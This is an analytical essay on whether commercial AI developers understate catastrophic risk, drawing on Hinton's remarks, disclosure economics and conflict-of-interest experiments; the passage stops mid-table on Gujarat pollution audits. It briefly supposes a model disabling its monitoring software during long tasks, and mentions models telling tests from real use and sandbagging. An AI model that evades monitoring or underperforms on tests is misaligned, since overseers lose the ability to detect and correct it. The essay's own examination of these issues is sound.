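# Do commercial AI developers understate catastrophic risk? The argument from motive and the evidence for it

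## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Critics of the companies that build the most advanced AI often accuse them of understating its dangers. One such critic is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and worked at Google for about a decade before leaving in 2023. In July 2025, an interviewer on the podcast One Decision asked him what the big AI companies knew and were not telling the public. Hinton answered that many of the people in them were "downplaying the risks publicly" (*The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, 2025).

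Hinton said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, understands the risks and wants to do something about them. The press took this as a clear exception to the charge. *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (Kumar, 2025) put the charge first and the praise second. In the interview, the praise came first, as an example of how well some people inside the companies understand the danger. Hinton was therefore praising Hassabis's understanding and intentions, and he left open how fully Hassabis speaks about the risk in public.

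Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction, as distinct from other AI risks such as fake videos and lost jobs. Such a disaster could begin with a person misusing AI, for example to design a virus, or with an AI system acting against people on its own. According to the motive argument, AI companies tend to understate this risk because they profit when it looks low.

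### The companies, and what only they know

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three that come up most often in this dispute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are funded differently. DeepMind has been part of Google, a much larger business, since 2014. OpenAI raises money from private investors. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described the latest round in November 2026. Anthropic went public that same month, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic now has public shareholders,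 who can sell their shares as soon as they hear something they dislike.

Each of these companies also knows things about its models that outsiders can't look up. Its staff choose the training data, run the tests before release and watch how customers use the models. Much of what outsiders learn comes from documents that the developers write themselves, such as system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

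Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. The review also found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, and that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. If companies do understate the risks, legislators, journalists and customers come to underestimate them too, and few of them have the means to correct the error.

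### How an understatement comes about

A developer understates a risk when it presents the risk as smaller or better controlled than its own evidence, or a fair outside reading of that evidence, supports, even if everything it says is true.

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its new model will switch off the software that monitors it. Its testers run 180 short tasks and see no attempt. They also run 20 tasks that last a full day, and the model switches the monitor off in six of them. The company then writes in its system card that in 180 tests of standard length the model never interfered with monitoring. The sentence is accurate, but it will mislead a customer who plans to leave the model working overnight, because the relevant rate for that use is six in twenty.

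The day-long tests could be missing from the system card for several reasons, and people who make the motive argument often don't distinguish between them.

One possibility is deliberate concealment. Someone at the company saw the six failures, understood them, and left them out so as not to alarm buyers. If companies behave like this, their people should say different things in private than in public. There should also be internal documents that show the concealment, such as drafts with paragraphs struck out or instructions to staff about what not to mention. And their account should change when lying carries heavier penalties, for instance under oath.

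Motivated reasoning, which means sincerely reaching the conclusion one has an interest in reaching, leaves different evidence. In this case, the testers convince themselves that day-long tasks are unrealistic, or that a fault in the test produced the six failures. They would have looked much less hard for a fault if the result had been good news. They would say the same thing in private as in public, so a search of their emails would find nothing damning. The evidence would be a pattern in their judgement calls over the years, in which they repeatedly interpreted doubtful results as reassuring.

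A company's views may also shift without anyone changing their mind, because of who joins, stays or wins promotion. This is called a selection effect. Perhaps a tester who would have insisted on printing the six failures resigned last spring. On this account, the company's average view changes while individual views stay the same, and the people who leave are more worried than the people who stay. Selection can also make a company more worried on average, if it recruits people because they worry about AI.

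Only concealment is dishonest, because dishonesty requires believing one thing and conveying another. The tester who has come to think the long tasks are irrelevant may be careless, even culpably so, but is not lying. The customer is equally ill-informed in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help with concealment but would do very little about a team that has no secret to reveal.

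Hinton's remarks move between these versions. The charge that people understand the risks and downplay them in public describes concealment, or something close to it. Yet moments later in the same interview, Hinton described leaving Google without accusing anyone there of wrongdoing. He said the media love the story of an honest scientist who had to quit to tell the truth, but that it is a myth, and he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well. His boss had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked. Hinton thought self-censorship would be inevitable if he stayed, because "You can't take their money and then not be influenced" by the company's interests. Self-censorship falls between concealment and motivated reasoning, since a person who knowingly holds back a worry is concealing it, but after enough years may stop noticing the worry.

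Hinton has made a milder complaint elsewhere. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, that short-term profits drive the companies' owners, while researchers follow whatever problems interest them and don't start from the future of humanity. This complaint is about what people in the industry focus on, and it could be true even if none of them were lying.

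### Judging without the true figure

The claim would be easier to test if anyone knew how large the risk is. If a motor insurer played down the danger of driving at night, anyone could check the accident figures. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there are no past cases to count.

Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed that figure as "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We're creating alien beings’*). Hinton partly agrees that it lacks a scientific basis. He told Australian radio that month that experts estimate the risk by instinct, and that an honest estimate would be well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). In a BBC interview, he called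 10 percent a not unreasonable guess and added that nobody knows how to produce a sound one, according to a Chinese-language account (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿*).

Huang and Hinton disagree about how to respond to rough estimates of catastrophic risk. Huang wants people to stop making them. Hinton answers that people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. That may be a good reason for caution, but no one can use such a rough estimate to prove that someone has understated the risk. If a chief executive puts the risk at 2 percent, no one can show that the true figure is 15 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would not prove the executive right either, because an event with a 15 percent chance usually does not happen.

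Outsiders can check whether a company's public statements match what the company, or somebody with access to its models, has grounds to believe. They can do this in at least four ways, all of them flawed.

The most direct test is to compare public statements with private ones. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic shortly before its share offering. 凤凰网 reported Coxon's claim that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the media while voicing fear in private. If Coxon is right, that is evidence of concealment, because people who had sincerely talked themselves into optimism would say the same things in public and in private. But the public hears private remarks second-hand, usually from people who have left, and Coxon's post, as quoted by 凤凰网, names nobody. Confidentiality agreements keep other witnesses quiet, a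 complaint that current and former employees of frontier developers made in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

A company's own test results can also reveal motivated reasoning, because the recorded results stay fixed while the company's interpretation of them changes. They can also count in a company's favour if it acts on unwelcome ones. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their testers could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. However, outsiders mostly see the results that a company chooses to publish. The tests have also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Dangerous abilities may therefore go unnoticed before release, so a company could report its results faithfully and still understate the risk.

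Outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR and the UK AI Security Institute, are independent bodies that test developers' models or review their safety claims. They are the best check on selection effects. A company full of optimists will tend to design optimistic tests, and neither its emails nor its test results will reveal a problem. An evaluator with no shares in the company and no release date to meet might design different tests. Yet evaluators depend on the developer for access. As Wood describes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This suggests that evaluators had previously had much less access.

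Legal liability is the remaining check. A company that offers shares to the US public files a Form S-1, where it must describe what could go wrong in a section on risk factors. Investors can sue over a serious omission, so executives who might understate a danger in an interview have reason to be more careful in the filing. But their lawyers have reason to list even remote dangers, because doing so carries almost no legal risk. A mention of human extinction in a filing is therefore weak evidence of what the executives expect. A specific fact that the company had not disclosed before would be stronger evidence.

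These checks err in different directions. Former employees and securities lawyers probably tend to overstate the risk, and published test results to understate it. A gap that appears in only one check is therefore weak evidence, but it is hard to dismiss if the same gap appears in several.

### A bias in either direction

Companies might also overstate the risk. According to the hype charge, they do so to look powerful or to shape regulation to their advantage. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, pointed out that investors bought Anthropic's shares despite Amodei's warnings that AI might wipe out humanity.

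Hinton's July 2025 statement fits some developers better than others, and by November 2026 he was drawing distinctions himself. He told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic at least warned of the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument for continuing despite them in case China gets there first. Critics may think a company is wrong to take a risk even if it is candid about it, but only the candour is at issue here.

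A biased speaker may still be right. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers depend on and would probably lose business in a slowdown, but the 10 to 20 percent figure could still be baseless. Hinton told One Decision that he is now responsible to nobody, which makes him freer to speak but doesn't make his estimate more accurate. A developer that profits when the risk looks low may be reporting its evidence accurately when it says the risk is low. Its motive is a reason to check the statement, but the check has to use other evidence.

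## The theory: how profit and competition could bias what companies say

A company that sells something risky usually knows more about the risk than the people who might buy it, ban it or be hurt by it. Economists have studied sellers with this kind of advantage since about 1970. Some of their results show how a developer could profit by making a danger look small, while others show why the attempt ought to fail, because sensible listeners assume the worst when a seller withholds information.

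### Who feels the pressure

A company's chief executive, finance staff, testers and lawyers have different reasons to slant what they say, and they slant different things. The motive argument is often made as if a company were one person with one motive.

Race pressure is the push to move faster because a rival will take the market if one waits. It falls mostly on founders and chief executives. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who hold a model back for extra testing can lose customers to those who don't. The companies admit to the pressure. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Felstead's (2025) *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow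 AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating. Developers could try to escape theirs by agreeing to test each other's models or to pause together. Felstead argues that fear of US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter them. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what the law allows.

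The effect of race pressure on what an executive says is less obvious. An executive determined to go ahead can argue that the danger is real but that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, which doesn't understate the risk. But the same executive may be tempted to understate it when they have to show that their company's next model is fit for release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing AI as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported. OpenAI would lose no ground to its rivals in a slowdown that bound every company, so Altman could sincerely want one and still have a reason to present OpenAI's next model as safe.

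Money is only part of what drives the race. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, suggests that company leaders press on because they think someone else will do it anyway, believe humanity is better off if their own company builds advanced AI first, trust themselves to handle the problem, and are rewarded by the market in the short term. Häggström rules out ignorance, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but concedes that guessing at other people's psychology is fraught. If the guess is right, there is ample room for motivated reasoning. For example, a founder who started a company to be the careful one has a strong interest in believing that its precautions are good enough.

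Competition also makes companies fix some faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of chatbots that make things up. Customers notice these errors, so the company that fixes them will win business from its competitors. On this account, the market does little to make companies reduce catastrophic risk, because customers can't observe a catastrophe that has never happened, and a company that spends money on preventing one gets little credit for it. Trout works for an AI insurer and recommends compulsory insurance for developers, and so has a commercial interest in the analysis, but this part of it doesn't depend on insurance.

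Founders, finance staff and employees who own shares also have to think about the company's valuation. Investors in AI are paying mainly for profits that don't exist yet. Trout estimates that in 2025 they valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue, and Elon Musk's company xAI at about 800 times. The sums have grown since. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. It also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. The developers will have to earn a return on that spending.

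People in this position have reason to emphasize growth and to leave out anything that could justify delaying a release or passing a stricter law. A young company that misses its growth targets may lose its backers and have to close or sell itself. Trout infers that its managers worry most about falling behind. Their audience may not want bad news either, since many of the people who might press a developer for unwelcome facts would lose money if those facts came out. About 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a third of American wealth is in the same shares.

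Release schedules put pressure on product managers, testers and whoever writes the system card. Bengio and colleagues note that the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, depend on how many rounds of attack they carry out and what tools the model can use. Testers with little time or access often miss faults, so finding nothing doesn't show that the risk is low. A team given two weeks instead of two months can therefore write truthfully that it found no sign of a dangerous ability, but mislead readers by leaving out how long it looked. Trout cites press reports of leading companies rushing such tests or running them only after release.

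A deadline doesn't always lead a company to understate risk. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risk needed further research. Häggström criticises OpenAI's decision to release the model with that question open, but the company had told its readers that it was open.

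Calling its own product unsafe creates problems for a company's lawyers, sales staff and press officers. If a company writes that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it gives a regulator grounds to intervene and a business customer a reason to wait. If an attack followed, the statement would help a victim's lawyer prove that the company knew of the risk. A cautious company lawyer would therefore prefer staff to write "potential concern" and to raise anything stronger by telephone. The public and colleagues in other departments would then see a milder account.

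Liability can also encourage companies to disclose risks, because courts may punish a seller who knew of a danger and failed to warn. According to Mills, optimists including President Trump cite civil and criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products. The strength of this pressure is unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that harms from AI are hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Companies may therefore be harder to sue if they disclose less.

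Rivals may even help keep bad news quiet, because customers tend to judge an industry as a whole. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that the two abruptly settled under pressure from the owners of other nuclear plants, who wanted no more bad publicity.

### What the firm stands to lose, and what everyone else does

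Economists call it a market failure when the people who profit from an activity don't bear its full cost. Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to AI, writing that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the amount of risk reduction that would be best for society. Many harms from AI fall on people who neither built the system nor bought it, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that are thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed the drafts, though the independent writers had the final say. The passage is about how much companies do to reduce risk, not how they describe it, but an example with invented numbers helps to show how doing too little could lead to misdescribing the risk.

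The figures in this example are illustrative. A firm has a new model ready. Releasing it would earn the firm $10 billion and bring society $30 billion, including the firm's profit. The model might also cause a catastrophe that costs society $10 trillion, but the firm can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Release pays, on average, when the gain exceeds p times the loss. In billions of dollars:

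- for the firm, 10 − 1,000p > 0, so p must be below 1 percent;
- for society, 30 − 10,000p > 0, so p must be below 0.3 percent.

If the risk lies between 0.3 and 1 percent, the firm gains from release while society loses, because the firm keeps a third of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. If it stood to lose $3.3 trillion, a third of the harm, it would gain from release only when society did.

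Insurance could not close a gap of this size. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion. Still, Trout doubts that limited liability is the main problem. Trout's gut feeling is that Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. The race for market share seems to be the stronger influence.

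Adding a rival to the example shows this. Suppose another company has an equally useful and equally risky model, which it would release with 80 percent probability if the firm waits, but not if the firm goes ahead. Waiting then reduces both the expected harm and the expected benefit to society by only a fifth. The balance between them is the same, so society's limit remains 0.3 percent.

The firm's own limit rises to 5 percent. If it waits, it gives up the whole $10 billion, since it gets none of the rival's profits, but it avoids only a fifth of the danger. It therefore gains from release if 10 is greater than 0.2 × 1,000p. This assumes that a catastrophe would ruin the firm whichever company caused it, which is reasonable for a disaster on this scale, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima hurt the whole nuclear industry. If a catastrophe ruined only the company responsible,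 the firm's limit would stay at 1 percent.

Now suppose that the firm's own staff put the risk at 0.6 percent. The average results, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| At a risk of 0.6 percent | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| The firm releases | +4 | −30 |
| The firm waits, with no rival | 0 | 0 |
| The firm waits, and a rival may release | −4.8 | −24 |

A regulator who cares about society will approve the model only if the risk is below 0.3 percent, but has to rely on the firm for the estimate. If the firm reports 0.6 percent, the regulator will block the release. If it reports 0.2 percent and the regulator believes it, the firm is $4 billion better off. If the firm also has a rival outside the regulator's reach, perhaps in another country, the false report is worth $8.8 billion, because the firm avoids the $4.8 billion it would expect to lose by waiting. The rival also gives the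 firm a reason to understate any risk between 0.3 and 5 percent, rather than only risks between 0.3 and 1 percent.

A fine could remove the incentive to lie, but it would have to be very large. If the regulator had a one in ten chance of catching the lie, the fine would have to be more than $40 billion to outweigh a gain of $4 billion. The regulator would also need proof of what the firm believed, such as an internal memo with the figure 0.6 in it, which gives the firm a reason not to write one.

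Nobody at the firm has to lie, either. The figures 0.6 and 0.29 percent differ by a factor of about two, and experts' estimates in this field differ by far more. An analyst can account for that difference in good faith by settling two or three doubtful assumptions in the direction that suits the firm.

One objection is that executives would die in a real catastrophe along with everybody else, which a calculation in dollars leaves out. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, and the objection holds that AI executives who thought the risk was that high would stop for their own sake. This is a good reason to doubt that they privately expect disaster and conceal it. It is weaker in a race, because an executive who thinks a rival will probably go ahead anyway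 can remove only a fifth of the personal danger by waiting. It also doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since fear of death is another reason to want to believe that the risk is small.

Companies can collectively understate risk even if they are all honest and public-spirited. Suppose five companies agree to release only if the risk is below 0.3 percent. The true risk is 0.6 percent, and their estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 percent, which are right on average. Only the company with the 0.2 percent estimate releases, and it sincerely tells the public that the risk is 0.2 percent. This selection effect can occur without a profit motive. Trout describes it under its usual name, the unilateralist's curse, and notes that it gets worse as the number of companies grows.

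### Why silence should give a company away

So far, the regulator has believed whatever the firm says. In two papers from 1981, the listener is as shrewd as the speaker, and the conclusion is far more optimistic.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from zero to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the count and may as well disclose it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved essentially the same result for an interested party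 who selects facts to show a decision-maker, such as a salesman facing a customer or a regulated firm facing its regulator.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose companies A, B and C have tested their models and put the risk at 0.1, 0.6 and 2 percent, respectively. Customers want the safest model. They know the three results, but not which company got which.

If all three companies keep quiet, customers can only assume that each company's figure is the average, 0.9 percent. Company A looks better if it publishes its figure of 0.1 percent, so it does. Customers now know that the silent companies are B and C, whose average is 1.3 percent, so B gains by publishing its 0.6 percent. Everyone can then work out that C's figure is 2 percent, whether or not C publishes it.

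Economists call this unravelling. If it described the AI industry, the motive argument would be right that each company wants to look safe but wrong that this leads companies to understate risk, because the same motive would lead them to disclose all their results. A law against lying would be enough, without one that compels disclosure.

However, this result holds only if outsiders can check a claim, as they can by opening a box of apples, know that the seller has the information, and are suspicious enough to assume that silence means the worst possible news. Milgrom acknowledges that these conditions are strong. In effect, the buyer in the model can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know".

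A low estimate of catastrophic risk is hard to check, because years without a catastrophe don't prove it right. Grossman shows that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when buyers can't check quality directly. A car maker may be unable to prove that its cars are well built, but it can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers will distrust a maker who offers less than full cover. A developer worth $1 trillion can't offer a credible warranty against a loss of $10 trillion. This is true even if the developer is good, so customers can't judge developers by the lack of a warranty.

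Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, and finds that the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this by assuming that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. A legislator who reads the summary of a long system card would need to be just as wary to avoid forming too favourable a view of the system.

Grossman's result may be more secure in practice than the model suggests. The model assumes that the seller never meets the buyer again, which gives the seller the greatest temptation to mislead. AI developers sell to the same businesses year after year, so losing those customers' trust would hurt them. But customers lose trust only if they discover they were misled, and for a risk that has never come about, that would usually take a leak, an outside evaluator or a lawsuit.

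### When outsiders cannot tell whether a test took place

Unravelling also breaks down if a silent company might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One of Dye's two theories, now a standard model in accounting research, is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has the information.

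The example of companies A, B and C changes if half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. The other half are equally likely to have found a risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 2 percent. A and B still publish their results, but customers can no longer conclude from C's silence that it found 2 percent, because C may never have run the test. An untested model has an average risk of 0.9 percent. Among silent developers, three are untested for every one that found 2 percent, so customers estimate each silent developer's risk at about 1.2 percent. By staying silent, C has understated its risk by nearly half.

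If only one developer in ten runs the test, silence looks better still, at about 0.94 percent. Keeping a bad result quiet is safer when fewer developers test. This hurts the developers that never tested, because customers suspect them of hiding something.

A test that is sometimes inconclusive has the same effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who learns that a product is good says so, while one who learns that it is bad keeps quiet. The buyer can't tell the quiet seller from one whose test was inconclusive, and so overrates the bad product. AI developers are in a similar position, because their test results are often open to interpretation.

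Outsiders therefore need to know which tests a company has run almost as much as they need the results. A safety framework helps with this, because once a developer has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons, a system card that skips the subject looks suspicious. A company can also use its framework to disclose what it does not test for. Häggström notes that in April 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends during tests to be less capable than it is, among the abilities it was studying but not yet testing for. Readers of that document knew that if OpenAI reported nothing about sandbagging, it had no result to report. But a framework doesn't tell outsiders about tests that staff think up later and run privately, so bad results from those tests are the easiest to withhold.

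### Assurances that nobody can check

Much of what companies say about catastrophic risk is too vague to verify even in principle. No test could contradict an executive who says "we take safety extremely seriously" or "we're confident in our safeguards." Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a receiver can learn from an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. The sender knows a number, such as the size of a risk, and sends a message to the receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the number falls. A more precise message would not be credible, because the receiver knows that the sender would be tempted to distort it. The closer the two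 parties' interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

The firm with the new model wants to release it whenever the risk is below 1 percent, so it will say "safe enough" whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 0.9 percent. The regulator learns only that the risk is below 1 percent. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 0.5 percent, which is above society's limit, so the regulator should refuse. It would then also refuse a model with a risk of 0.1 percent, which society would want released. If the firm's own limit were 0.5 percent, the average risk when it said "safe enough" would be 0.25 percent, and the regulator could accept the claim. With a rival, the firm would say "safe enough" at any risk up to 5 percent, and the regulator would learn even less from it.

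The regulator here and the customers of A, B and C know a company's motive and allow for it, so they don't believe whatever it tells them. The theory therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a developer's assurances carry little information than to the claim that they deceive. Listeners are deceived only if they discount the assurances too little, either because they don't know how strong the company's interest is or because they don't think about it. A fund manager who reads company announcements for a living probably discounts them heavily, while a voter who hears part of a radio interview may not discount it at all.

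### When danger also sells

The size of the bias depends on quantities that nobody has measured, including the share of the harm a company would bear, its chance of getting caught and how far its listeners already discount what it says. Changing the illustrative figures can reverse the result. If release earned the firm $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and no rival were waiting, its limit would be 0.2 percent. It would then be more cautious than society would want and would have no reason to mislead the regulator.

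The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because the firm in the example has only one audience. A regulator who hears that a model is dangerous may block it, but an investor may conclude that it is powerful. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1 percent rise in value is worth $10 billion, as much as the firm in the example earns from the whole release. Alarming talk might also lead to safety rules that a large developer can afford to follow and a small competitor can't. The accusation that developers hype risk assumes that they benefit in ways like these.

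A company can have both motives at once. It might play up the dangers of the AI it expects to build in five years, which makes its shares look valuable, and play down the dangers of the model it wants to sell next month. Or the two motives might roughly cancel out, leaving its statements close to what its staff believe. The outcome depends on how investors, customers and regulators respond to talk of danger, and the theoretical models take those responses as given.

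## Experiments on conflicts of interest and the record of other industries

Economic theory can show when a company would gain by understating a danger, but not how much a stake in the answer changes people's conclusions. Psychologists and economists have measured this effect by randomly assigning people a stake and comparing their judgements. None of the experiments described here involved AI.

### Taking sides in a lawsuit

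*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports a much-cited experiment in which pairs of people were asked to settle a lawsuit. One person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew the other had too. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. The judge had awarded $30,560, and a guess within $5,000 of that earned a $1 bonus, according to the economist David Autor's lecture *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

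People playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as much, on average, as people playing the driver, according to a summary of this series of experiments in Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff's *Creating Convergence* (1997). The 1995 experiment tested when the bias arose by varying when people learned which side they were on. Delay cost both people in a pair money, but 28 percent of the pairs who knew their sides before reading the testimony failed to settle in the half hour allowed, compared with 6 percent of those who found out only after reading and guessing. People seem to find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to slant an honest estimate afterwards. A developer's staff nearly always know which side they are on before they see a test result.

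The true effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one of the statistical analyses favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, and they traced the whole difference in settlements to how people weighed the legal arguments.

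Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the bias, using the same lawsuit and 98 business students. The students earned money or course credit for guessing the award accurately, yet the two sides' guesses were $21,783 apart on average. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from chance, and only 4 percent of them failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the rest. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

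If the same holds inside an AI company, a training session on motivated reasoning will do little good. Requiring the people who want to release a model to write the case against releasing it might do more, though an exercise that worked on students for half an hour could become a formality when a company repeats it for every release.

### Valuing a company for a client

The people who test AI models are supposed to be impartial, unlike the parties to a lawsuit. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied people who are also expected to be impartial, starting with 139 professional auditors at one of the big American accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined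 working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor.

This difference is modest, and the difference on a second measure, how favourably the auditors would have prepared the accounts themselves, was not statistically significant. But the auditors had reason to guard against bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

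The second experiment tested whether people believed their own slanted judgements. It had 112 paid volunteers negotiate the sale of a company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers first gave their clients a valuation, then gave the experimenters a private one, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of professors.

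The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. If they had been knowingly exaggerating for their clients, they could have dropped the exaggeration in private and collected the bonus. Most of them seem to have believed what they had told their clients. They knew that their role had affected them, but they thought it had moved the two sides only about $1 million apart, when the real gap was nearly $8 million.

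Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for a bonus at the client's discretion. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only about nine advisers in each combination of role and payment, this second experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every adviser the flat fee and still found a gap, of $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Whether the advisers had met their clients made no clear difference either. Advisers with nothing to gain still favoured their clients. In the motive argument, the bias comes from profit, but these results suggest that a salaried researcher with no shares in the company could be biased too.

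Paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias in any of these experiments, but the rewards were tiny and participants got no feedback to learn from. Larger rewards might work better, though someone would have to know the right answer to pay them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help either. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that it can make advice more biased, according to an abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, partly because advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel licensed to bias their advice further. Professionals also seem to be poor judges of the rules that bind them, which is relevant here because AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks. Research publicised by Carnegie Mellon University found motivated bias in how professionals assess conflict-of-interest policies. Loewenstein said the idea came from hearing objections to one hospital's policy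 and wondering whether they would sound as ridiculous if they were about another field.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most persuasive experiment ran for two years in a working industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The safeguards are strict on paper. Auditors can lose their licence for false reports, and a firm may audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row.

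Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform of this system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the reformed system, in which plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The researchers allocated auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

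Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. This allowed auditors' reports to be compared with actual chimney emissions in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
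| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
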